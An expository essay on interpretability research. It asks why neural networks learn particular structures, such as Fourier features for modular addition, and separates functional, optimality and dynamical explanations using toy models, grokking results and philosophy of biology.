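# Why a learned structure is useful and why gradient descent produces it

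## Background: networks, gradient descent and modular addition

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the insides of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers who study trained networks often find orderly structure in them, such as numbers laid out around a circle, or a few components that together carry out a recognizable algorithm. They usually explain the structure by what it lets the network do. That explanation may be right without showing why training produced this structure rather than another that could have done the same job. Why a structure is useful and why training produces it are easiest to separate in a very small task, adding two numbers on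 a clock face.

### Inside a network

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, a dataset, a task (a formula that scores performance on the data) and a learning rule.

The architecture is a chain of simple operations. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function to each sum. One common choice, ReLU, keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The multipliers in the sums are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The resulting numbers are activations, which vary with the input. A neuron is a single position in a layer, with its own weighted sum and activation.

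A single neuron is sometimes easy to interpret. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates strongly on the word "blue" and stays near zero otherwise. Changing its value shifts the output toward or away from blue things. But a neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations, such as a direction, that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects what the network does with it. A circuit is a part of the network's computation that contributes to a particular behavior. Its nodes are components or features, and its edges are the flow of information between them. Both definitions describe a trained network, not how training produced its weights.

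### Loss and the gradient step

For a task with a fixed list of possible answers, the network assigns each answer a probability. The usual score for training is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the right answer. The loss is ln 113, or about 4.73, when 113 possible answers have equal probabilities, and about 0.11 when the right answer has a probability of 90%. The training loss is the average over the examples used for training, and the test loss is the average over examples that the researchers hold back. Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the right answer gets the highest probability.

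Gradient descent lowers the training loss in small steps from a random starting point. At each step the computer works out, for every weight, how steeply the training loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The list of all these slopes is the gradient. Each weight then moves a short distance against its slope. Most of the networks discussed here also train with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Written out, with θ for the whole list of weights, L for the training loss and ∇L for its gradient, one step is

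θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t)).

Here η is the learning rate, which scales the step, and λ is the strength of the decay. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used η = 0.2 and λ = 0.0001 in one small experiment. With these values, if a weight is 0.5 and its slope is 0.3, one step subtracts 0.06 for the gradient and 0.00001 for the decay, leaving 0.43999.

Weight decay has a small effect at each step, but the effect accumulates because it acts at every step, whether or not the loss gradient opposes it. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained with a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, which shrinks every weight by 0.1% per step. A weight that received no gradient from the loss would fall to about 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps, and their runs lasted 40,000 steps.

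*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) restates the well-known result that, for plain gradient descent, weight decay gives exactly the same steps as adding a penalty to the loss. In the notation above, the penalty is λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. We can therefore treat training as a search for the weights that minimize loss plus penalty. This equivalence fails for Adam, a popular optimizer that rescales each weight's step by the size of its past gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter prove that for rules of this kind, no strength of squared penalty reproduces the effect of the decay. Their variant, AdamW, applies the decay separately from the rescaled gradient. Many modular addition experiments use AdamW, including those of Nanda and colleagues, so for those runs it is only approximately right to treat training as minimizing loss plus penalty.

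A plain gradient step depends only on the current weights, the slope of the training loss at those weights, and two constants. It does not use held-out examples, so it cannot respond to test accuracy. A much better solution may exist far from the current weights, but it has no effect on the next step unless the training loss slopes toward it from there. Optimizers such as Adam also use past gradients. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) gives the general form, which replaces the gradient with an update computed from the current weights and the gradients so far. This update still does not use test data or information about distant solutions.

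(Test accuracy does have one way in, through people. Researchers try several learning rates and decay strengths and keep the ones that work. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, tuned theirs on trial runs of modular addition and one other task. That selection happens between runs, though, and no step within a run makes use of it.)

Theorists often replace the steps of gradient descent with gradient flow, the limit in which the steps become infinitely small and the weights follow a differential equation. Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value during training. Training is still hard to understand because there are so many of these quantities and they interact.

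### Addition on a clock face

Modular addition means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after division by some number p. With p = 12 it is clock arithmetic, with 0 in place of 12, so 9 + 5 = 14 becomes 2. The complete task is a table of 12 × 12 = 144 sums. Researchers mostly use a larger p that is prime. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and they trained on 30% of the pairs and tested on the rest. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used p = 23 and, for most experiments, trained on the whole table, which makes training steadier but leaves no pairs for testing.

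The network receives each number as a "one-hot" list of p entries. The list for 5 has a 1 in the place reserved for 5 and zeros elsewhere, so nothing in it marks 5 as closer to 6 than to 90. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku puzzle, since the network can learn the properties of each symbol only from the equations in which it appears. For such a network, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the nonzero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the symbols renamed. If the trained weights place the numbers in a circle, that arrangement did not come from the input encoding.

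Wang and colleagues use about the simplest network possible for this task. For each possible value of the first number, it stores a list of 2,000 weights, called an embedding, that represents that value. It stores a separate set of embeddings for the second number. To compute 40 + 90, the network looks up the embeddings of 40 and 90, adds them entry by entry, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each of the 2,000 results. A last set of weights turns those into 113 scores, one per possible answer, and a standard formula (the softmax) turns the scores into probabilities.

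That comes to 678,000 weights for about 10,200 training pairs, which is more than enough to store the answers one by one, and this does happen. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues gave a tenth of the training pairs random answers and turned off weight decay. The network fitted all of its training pairs, including the random ones, but its test accuracy was zero. So a low training loss doesn't show that the network has found the rule.

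### Splitting a list into frequencies

The structure that researchers find in networks that do learn the rule is periodic, and the tool for seeing it is the discrete Fourier transform. Take one neuron and write down its input weight for each number from 0 to p − 1. That is a list of p numbers, u(0), u(1), and so on. For an odd p, any such list is exactly a constant plus (p − 1)/2 cosine waves:

u(j) = c + A₁ cos(2πj/p + φ₁) + A₂ cos(2π·2j/p + φ₂) + …

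The wave with frequency k completes k full cycles as j goes once around the clock. Its magnitude Aₖ gives its height, and its phase φₖ gives its shift. To find both, one multiplies the list entry by entry with a cosine and a sine of that frequency and adds up each set of products. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies, because waves of frequency k and 113 − k pass through the same values at every whole number. One constant, 56 magnitudes and 56 phases make 113 numbers, as many as the list has, so the transform neither adds nor loses information. When p is prime, every wave except the constant visits all p points of the circle before it repeats. On a 12-hour clock, by contrast, the wave with frequency 4 repeats every three hours, so it has the same value at 1, 4, 7 and 10.

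Every list can be split up this way, even a random one, so a network's weights always contain Fourier components. We need to explain why so few of them are large after training. Random weights are spread over all 56 frequencies. In the embeddings trained by Nanda and colleagues, only six frequencies had components of notable size, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

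### Grokking and the two questions

A network's accuracy on held-out examples can rise from chance toward perfect long after the network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues named this grokking. In their main example, they trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under a thousand steps, but held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level.

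The network ends up with weights that work on pairs it never trained on, even though its performance on those pairs never influenced a gradient step. The fact that Fourier features generalize therefore can't explain why gradient descent produced them. If they grew for a reason, it must lie in the training loss, the weight decay and the starting weights.

Wang et al. distinguish two questions. The reverse question starts from a trained network and is about which circuit it implements and which parts of that circuit support generalization. The forward question starts from the data and is about why gradient-based training should produce such a circuit. They consider the reverse question largely answered for modular addition, but not the forward one, and they add that training need not discover Fourier features just because those features can represent the task. Their own attempt at the forward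 question derives the frequencies from statistics of the training data. He et al. divide the problem the same way, asking first how the trained network uses its Fourier features and then how those features emerge from a random initialization.

Explaining why a learned structure is useful does not also explain why gradient descent produces it. Doubling every number modulo 113 preserves the addition table: if a + b = c, then 2a + 2b = 2c. If we relabel the trained network's inputs and outputs this way, it solves the whole table exactly as well as before, but its five frequencies become 9, 28, 29, 31 and 43. Other multipliers give other sets, 56 in all. These sets are equally useful, so usefulness cannot explain why a training run ends with one particular set.

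The same difficulty arises in much larger networks. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has an embedding for each position in a text, and these embeddings trace out a helix. This shape might be useful because the model can use the angle between two positions to determine how far apart they are. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a post, describes the shape but doesn't explain why a helix should be the natural way for the model to represent position.

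## Three kinds of answer to why a structure exists

Someone who asks why GPT-2's position embeddings form a helix may want to know what the model does with the helix, whether any other shape would have scored as well in training, or how training turned random numbers into a helix. A correct answer to one of these questions can leave the other two unanswered.

### Functional, optimality and dynamical explanations

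A functional explanation describes the part a structure plays in the computation that lets one trained network do one particular thing. For instance, if a direction in the activations encodes a word's position, then shifting the activations along that direction should make the model treat the word as if it were at a different position. The explanation is wrong if the shift has no such effect, or if the model performs just as well after ablation (removal of the structure) and no other component has taken over its role.

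Being able to read information from a network doesn't explain why the network has that structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a researcher can recover the logical AND of every pair of inputs, with a small error, from suitable random one-layer networks. These networks are untrained, and nothing in them uses the ANDs.

An optimality explanation shows that a structure is optimal under the training objective, including its regularization. It depends on the architecture, the data and the objective, but not on the starting weights. It predicts that any optimizer that reaches the optimum will produce the structure, from any start, and that a different penalty may produce a different structure. A single set of weights that lacks the structure and does at least as well on the objective would refute it. For example, there are proofs that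 Fourier features maximize the margin in modular addition, where the margin is the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one. Even a correct proof may not apply to a given run, because the run may have stopped at weights that aren't optimal.

A dynamical explanation describes how updates from a given starting point, on given data, make a structure grow. Ideally it is an equation for some measure of the structure over time. It predicts when the structure appears, the order in which its parts form, and which starting points never produce it. It fails if the measured curve departs from the equation, or if an ingredient that should matter under the explanation turns out not to.

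Dynamical explanations are the rarest. Simon and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms trained networks contain, and have done less to explain how and why they form. Developmental interpretability is a research program that does study the training process. According to Barez and colleagues, its central claim is that many properties that are hard to analyze in one saved copy of a network become understandable when researchers follow their development.

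### Two senses of "function"

Philosophers of biology faced the same problem with organs such as hearts and kidneys. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) attacked the assumption that we describe a part's function in order to explain why the part is there. On his definition, a part's function is something it can do in a system that a correct analysis uses to explain a larger capacity of that system. This does not depend on how the part got there. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes.

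An artificial pump can also circulate blood, so the use of the heart can't explain why the body contains a heart rather than a pump. Similarly, different sets of frequencies work equally well for modular addition, so their usefulness can't explain why a network learns one set rather than another. Cummins doesn't consider this gap in the explanation serious in itself. His main objection is that, in natural systems, what a part does isn't one of the reasons it came to be there. He imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic when a building collapsed. The local people have used it as a sundial for centuries, but nobody put it there for that purpose.

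He also points out that a part can have a function even if removing it changes nothing. The left kidney's function is to remove waste from the blood, although a person with a healthy right kidney could do without it. A fair ablation test must therefore also remove the duplicates.

Larry Wright had defended the opposite view in a 1973 article, which decisively changed the direction of the debate, according to Godfrey-Smith (1993) in *Functions*. For Wright, the function of a part is the effect that explains why the part is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but pumping is their function because it explains why hearts are there. A function claim in Wright's sense is therefore a claim about history and needs historical evidence.

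A sentence like "these features are for adding numbers" can be meant in Cummins's sense or in Wright's. An ablation on the finished network supports it in Cummins's sense, and it's easy to go on to assume Wright's sense without noticing that the ablation isn't evidence for that.

### A model with two weights

The difference shows up in about the smallest model that has any internal structure. It takes a number x, multiplies it by a weight u, multiplies the result by a weight v, and outputs uvx. Suppose that the right output is x itself and that the inputs have a mean square of 1. The training loss is then

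L = (uv − 1)²/2,

and every pair of weights with uv = 1 solves the task exactly. Under gradient flow, each weight moves against its own slope:

du/dt = (1 − uv)v

dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

Multiply the first equation by 2u and the second by 2v. Both right-hand sides become 2(1 − uv)uv, so their difference is zero:

d(u² − v²)/dt = 2(1 − uv)uv − 2(1 − uv)uv = 0.

The imbalance u² − v² therefore keeps its starting value, D, for the whole run. If the run ends at a solution, then v = 1/u, and solving u² − 1/u² = D gives u² = (D + √(D² + 4))/2. Three starts come out like this:

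| Start (u, v) | Imbalance D | End (u, v) | u² + v² at the end | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 4 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2.00 | 0 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |

Starting the model at (2, 0) or at (0.1, 0) gives the same initial function (zero for every input) and the same final function. Only the weights and the speed differ. The product uv takes 0.17 units of time to reach one half from (2, 0), and 3.0 units from (0.1, 0). *Get rich quick* (2024) gives exact solutions for a version in which u is a list of weights. In that version, starts with the same product but different balance also follow differently shaped paths.

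Both solutions have the same functional explanation, which is that each weight rescales the signal and the two factors cancel. Without weight decay, the objective can't explain the difference between the solutions, because every point on the curve uv = 1 has zero loss. It explains why the product is 1, but not why u is 2.06.

Weight decay breaks most of this tie. Its penalty, here λ(u² + v²)/2, is smaller for the balanced solution, whose squares sum to 2.00, than for the lopsided one, whose squares sum to 4.47. For λ below 1, the best weights are u = v = √(1 − λ), or the same pair with both signs negative. Optimality therefore explains balance, but a run can stay unbalanced for a long time because the imbalance shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). For λ = 0.01, a run from (2, 0) gets close to uv = 1 within two units of time, but the imbalance then halves only about every 35 units, so the network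 is still lopsided at ten units.

The starting point determines whether training reaches the positive or the negative pair, because the objective doesn't distinguish between them either. Adding the two flow equations gives d(u + v)/dt = (1 − uv)(u + v), so u + v never changes sign, with or without decay. Starting at (0.1, 0) leads to the positive pair, and starting at (−0.1, 0) leads to the negative one.

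From (0.1, −0.1), the sum u + v is zero and stays there. The loss falls steadily from 0.51 to 0.50 as the weights shrink toward the origin, where both slopes are zero. A slightly different start avoids this failure. From (0.1, −0.099), the sum is slightly positive, so it grows and the run ends near (1, 1). *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) shows that fast convergence is guaranteed for this same loss if the starting weights are imbalanced enough or their product is already close enough to the target. The start at (0.1, −0.1) meets neither condition.

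A small change to the model makes the failure robust. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, replaces uv by v·ReLU(u). If u is zero or negative, the output is zero and so are both slopes. The loss stays at 0.5 forever, although u = v = 1 would still solve the task. A random start that is symmetric around zero lands in this dead region half the time. (In a larger network, a neuron is dead in this way only if it is inactive on every training example.)

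The conservation law holds for gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. Hofmann shows that one step with learning rate η multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(uv − 1)². From (2, 0) with η = 0.1, the imbalance drops from 4 to about 3.94, then stops changing as the error goes to zero. If the targets are noisy, the error never settles at zero, and when the noise is small, the drift toward balance continues. Balanced solutions have no lower loss here than unbalanced ones. The drift comes from the finite steps, so the loss alone doesn't explain it.

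A version of the law also holds for networks with many weights. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that, at every neuron, the sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant under gradient flow. So if all the weights start small, the layers' weights stay similar in overall size.

### Where the data come in

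"Because the data are like that" sounds like a fourth kind of answer. It isn't, because facts about the data do nothing until an objective or an update rule turns them into weights. For general inputs x and targets y, the loss of the two-weight model is

L = A(uv)²/2 − B·uv + a constant,

where A is the average of x² and B is the average of xy. These two numbers are all that the training set contributes. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) has the same result for linear networks of any width, with two matrices in place of A and B. There too, the starting weights alone fix the imbalance.

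In an optimality explanation without decay, the data enter through the ratio B/A, which is the best value of uv. In a dynamical explanation, they also affect the speed of training. If we double every x and every y, A and B both quadruple, so the best value of uv is unchanged but gradient flow reaches it four times as fast. The data determine the curve of solutions, but gradient flow keeps the imbalance constant whatever the data, so the point it reaches on that curve depends on the starting weights. Wang and colleagues likewise need a rule that converts their training statistics into weights.

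### Local and global usefulness

There is an obvious objection to separating use from origin so sharply. Gradient descent does respond to usefulness: it strengthens whatever lowers the loss.

This makes networks a better case for Wright than organisms are, at least on Cummins's account of organisms. Cummins holds that mutation changes a genetic plan without regard to what the resulting organ does, and that "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set". His example is the contractile vacuole, which pumps excess water out of freshwater protozoa. Marine protozoa have it too, although they have the opposite problem. *Functional Analysis and Etiology*, a reply to Cummins, accepts that functional analysis mainly explains what a system can do, but objects to ruling out any role for a part's function in its origin.

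Gradient descent does alter the plan. Under gradient flow, every weight moves at a speed equal to minus its slope, so the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −Σ (∂L/∂θᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over all the weights. Each weight's movement lowers the loss or leaves it alone. It can be literally true that a weight grew because growing lowered the loss. There is evidence at the level of whole features as well: *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), which studies a task that extends modular addition to longer sequences, shows that networks acquire Fourier features greedily, in an order that depends on their importance.

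But the usefulness in that equation is local: the effect on the training loss of a tiny change in one weight while all the others stay fixed. When people call a structure useful, they usually mean something global, namely how much worse the network would do without the whole structure. A structure can be useful in this global sense even when its weights have no local usefulness. At the origin of the two-weight model, the slopes for both weights are zero, because the slope for u is proportional to v and the slope for v is proportional to u, yet changing both weights together could remove the entire loss. At the solution (1, 1), both slopes are zero again, although zeroing either weight would raise the loss from 0 to 0.5, and gradient descent never used that increase in an update.

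At (0.1, −0.1), the slopes are 0.101 for u and −0.101 for v, so gradient descent lowers u and raises v. Both changes reduce the loss, but they lead to a point where descent stops making progress.

Even when training succeeds, an ablation can be a poor guide to how a weight got its value. In the run from (2, 0), zeroing either final weight raises the loss by 0.5, so the two look equally important. But u was at 97% of its final value before training began, while v started at 0. Someone who concludes from the ablation that training built u because it was useful will be wrong about nearly all of u's value.

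Something similar may happen in language models. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) tracked features through the training of two small models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In each model, they picked out about 50 features that stayed stable in at least four of the six copies saved after training began. Roughly a third of these features were already weakly active before the first update.

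In Pythia-410M, removing the lasting features together raised the loss by 0.52, while removing a similar number of less stable features with comparable positions at the end of training raised it by 0.14. The gap was in the same direction in the smaller model (0.90 against 0.57), but the error bars overlapped. As Stecher and colleagues say, this evidence is correlational. Stability may make features important, or training may preserve features because much already depends on them. Either way, the features' final positions would not have distinguished the two groups.

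### What use still reveals about origin

We can still infer that a trained network has a certain property if every solution has that property and the run has found a solution. In the two-weight model, a loss of zero guarantees that u and v have the same sign. Cummins accepts this kind of inference, as when a biologist infers from photosynthesis that a plant contains chlorophyll, but he points out that it doesn't explain what put the chlorophyll there.

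Weight decay permits a stronger inference about why a structure persists. Once a run with plain gradient descent has settled, the two terms of the update must cancel, so the slope of the loss for each weight θ equals −λθ. The loss gradient therefore offsets the decay on every nonzero weight. For λ = 0.01, the balanced solution has u = v = 0.995, and the loss pushes each weight up by as much as the decay pulls it down. The weights are still there because they lower the training loss, so lowering it is their function in Wright's sense. This doesn't show that they first appeared for that reason. In a run from (2, 0), nearly all of u was there before the first update, and after a small early rise it only shrinks.

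Showing that a structure grew because it was useful requires evidence from the period when it grew. The test is whether making the structure slightly stronger at that time would have lowered the training loss. If it would not have done so at any point during the growth, local usefulness did not produce the structure, even if the finished network depends on it, and the cause must be something else, such as the starting weights or weight decay. A positive result is weaker evidence, because a structure is a pattern across many weights, and those weights may also do other things that lower the loss. Similarly, a careless version of this test would suggest that the sound of a heartbeat is useful, because a heart that pumps harder also thumps louder.

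## What Fourier features do in modular addition

Few learned structures have as complete a functional explanation as the Fourier features in modular addition. Nanda and colleagues worked out how one trained network uses them to produce its answers. The network, a one-layer transformer, takes a, b and an equals sign as input and is trained to output a + b modulo 113. Four attention heads combine information about a and b at the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the two numbers. A layer of 512 ReLU neurons processes the result, and a final set of weights turns their activations into a score for each possible answer c.

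### Addition by rotation

For each of a few frequencies k, the embedding places the numbers on a circle. Write w for 2πk/p. The number a then sits at the angle wa, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). To add b, the network needs the point at the angle w(a + b), and two school identities give its coordinates:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

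A third identity compares that point with each candidate c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

The output weights store the values of cos(wc) and sin(wc), so this last step is only a weighted sum. The difficult step is the one before it, which multiplies values that come from a by values that come from b. Finally, the network adds up the results for all its frequencies:

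score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where αₖ is the height of each wave. Every wave peaks when c is the right answer.

For example, 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. With k = 1, each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270°, with coordinates (0, −1), and 5 is at 150°, with coordinates (−0.87, 0.5). The angle-addition identities give 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 for the cosine of the sum and (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 2, at 60°. The score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87 = 1 for c = 2, and 0.87 for c = 3.

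The right answer wins, but only by 0.13. A second frequency helps because it puts the close competitors somewhere else on the circle:

| Hours between c and the right answer | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Now the best wrong answer is a full point behind.

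With p = 113, a single frequency separates the right answer from the wrong ones much less well than several do together. At height 1, frequency 14 gives the right answer 1 and an answer that is off by 8 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one short of a full cycle. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so the two scores nearly cancel. An answer that is off by 16 scores high on both (0.994 and 0.96), but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. If all five of the network's frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) have height 1, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.59. That gap is 2.41, compared with 0.0015 for any single frequency. The loss depends on these gaps. To produce a gap of 10, a single frequency would need a height of about 6,500, while the five together would need a height of about 4 each.

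*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of frequencies needed for a good gap between the correct answer's score and the others grows only with the logarithm of p. By its formula, four randomly chosen frequencies are enough for p = 113 to give at least an even chance that every wrong answer trails by more than 10% of the top score. For p = 1,009, six are enough. In the trained networks it examined, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically with p.

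### What removing frequencies does

Nanda and colleagues first checked that the formula describes the network. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Products and squares of waves at one frequency mostly explain the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those activations with the fitted formulas raised the loss by only 3%.

They then removed parts of the scores. Deleting any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably, while deleting everything except the waves at those five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, to 0.00000007. They got a similar result one step earlier, at the neurons. The output weights use the neurons' activations almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only these directions halved the loss, and removing them while keeping the rest raised it to 5.27,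 higher than the 4.73 from giving every answer the same probability.

The ablations are strong evidence that the network needs these waves and nothing else in its scores. They are less informative about how the network multiplies the waves. According to the analysis of the attention heads, two of the four multiply waves, but only at frequencies 35 and 52. The other two have opposite attention patterns but otherwise almost identical outputs, so together they just add the embeddings of a and b. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore arise in the ReLU neurons.

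### The pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the method above the "clock" and asked whether similar networks always learn it. For p = 59, they trained one transformer with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which gives a and b the same fixed weight whatever their values and so can't multiply them together. The constant-attention network also reached perfect accuracy and represented the numbers as points on circles, but its scores did not fit the clock formula.

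"The Clock and the Pizza" proposes that the network uses the midpoint between two numbers on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 add up to 2, and their midpoint lies at 210°, halfway from the center to the rim. Other pairs that add up to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the center. The midpoint of 0 and 2 is at 30°, 87% of the way to the rim, and that of 1 and 1 is at 30° on the rim itself. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the answer, since 2 × 210° = 420° and 2 × 30° = 60° are both the position of the 2.

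In symbols, the midpoint is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)),

and doubling its angle leads to the score

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

No step multiplies a value from a by a value from b. Doubling the angle needs only absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The extra factor in the score is also the method's weakness. If two numbers lie opposite each other, their midpoint is the center, whatever their sum. On a 12-hour clock, 4 + 10 = 2 and 5 + 11 = 4, but both pairs have their midpoint at the center. With an odd p, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some come close, and the network needs other frequencies to get those pairs right. Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only some of the circles in the embeddings. The constant-attention network was 32.8%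 accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three. The network with ordinary attention reached 100% with three. For each circle on its own, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained about 75%.

They had found the doubling by running the ReLU layer on every possible input, without explaining how it works inside. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) interprets the layer as numerical integration. Suppose that each neuron responds to the half-angle t = w(a + b)/2 with its own shift φ, and that its output weight is cos 2φ. If there are many neurons with evenly spread shifts, their sum approximates an integral:

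∫ ReLU(cos(t − φ)) cos(2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(2t),

taken over a full circle. The result is a wave in a + b, at twice the frequency of the input.

### One algorithm or two?

In 2023, this looked like a clear case of two algorithms for one task. Zhong and colleagues blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions and found a sharp transition between pizza-like and clock-like networks. Wider networks needed more ordinary attention before they became clock-like. They also found networks that were neither. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers had embeddings that counted as circular, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones. (The criterion was strict: the four main directions in the embeddings had to be almost pure waves, so a network that mixed several frequencies in one direction would fail it as well.)

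Later work has revised the contrast between clock and pizza. McCracken and colleagues found that in clock, pizza and simpler networks, the input to first-layer neurons before the ReLU is close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, at the same frequency. This conflicts less with the earlier fits than it seems to, because Nanda's group fitted the neurons' activations after the ReLU, and applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products of them.

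In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) proved that if the neurons have this form, and if their shifts for a and b follow the same distribution, then the inputs to the neurons at one frequency form either a filled disc, as in the pizza, or a doughnut-shaped surface. The inputs can't form the clock's circle, where only a + b matters. The researchers also analysed the two example networks that Zhong's group had published. In both, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variance in these inputs, and the points formed a disc. The researchers conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

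This undermines the 2023 description of the clock networks, at least for what reaches the neurons. The two kinds of network still behave differently on near-opposite pairs, because the constant-attention network's scores for the correct answer depend strongly on a − b, while the other network's depend on it much less. Clock and pizza networks seem best regarded as variants of one method that differ in how fully they cancel this dependence. Both use waves at a few frequencies and score each c by how well the waves line up. Barez and colleagues still summarize the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities, which remains right at that level of detail.

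McCracken and colleagues propose a more abstract description that covers all these variants. It builds on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us find a number modulo 91 from its remainders modulo 7 and 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The modulus 113 is prime, so it has no such factors. But a neuron with frequency 14 is active for a run of answers that are neighbors on its own circle, such as c − 8, c and c + 8, and this run can narrow down the answer as a remainder does. Neurons with other frequencies are active for other runs, and the right answer is where the runs overlap. This description fits more networks partly because it leaves out more detail, so its fit doesn't show that the networks share those details.

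### Matrices or cosets?

A similar dispute arose over other tasks. The integers modulo p form a group under addition, which means they are a set with a suitable rule for combining any two elements. Another group, S₅, consists of the 120 ways to reorder five objects. The task for S₅ is to find the single reordering that has the same effect as two given ones in succession.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the rotation method to any finite group using representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each group element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. They proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them together and then by the inverse of the matrix for c, and uses the sum of the result's diagonal entries as the score for c. When c is the correct answer, the result is the identity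 matrix, which has the largest diagonal sum. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, the diagonal sum is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), and each frequency w is a separate representation.

In a network trained on S₅, two representations, one using single numbers and one using 4 × 4 matrices, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons' activations raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55.

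Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons respond to cosets. A smaller group inside a larger one divides the larger one into equal-sized blocks, and each block is a coset. One example is the set of all reorderings that put object 5 first. In a typical neuron, the two inputs contribute values such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the contributions sum to zero exactly when the combined reordering is in the neuron's coset. An active neuron therefore rules out its coset, and enough neurons together rule out all but one answer.

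They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in the simplest representation, which only records whether a reordering is odd or even. They argued that most of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. They also had a result that the matrix account doesn't predict. If cancellation is what matters, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value should help, because the absolute value also registers negative sums. With this change, the average loss over 128 networks fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

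Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that the representation and coset accounts had both described real properties of the same neurons. In the 4 × 4 representation of S₅, the matrices shuffle five evenly spaced vectors. A neuron built from one of these vectors belongs to a single representation and is also constant on cosets, because every reordering that sends the vector to the same place gives the same value. Neither account had fully explained how the neurons combine. Chughtai and colleagues had treated the ReLU step as a black box, and the coset account allowed many choices of weights, some of which would perform badly.

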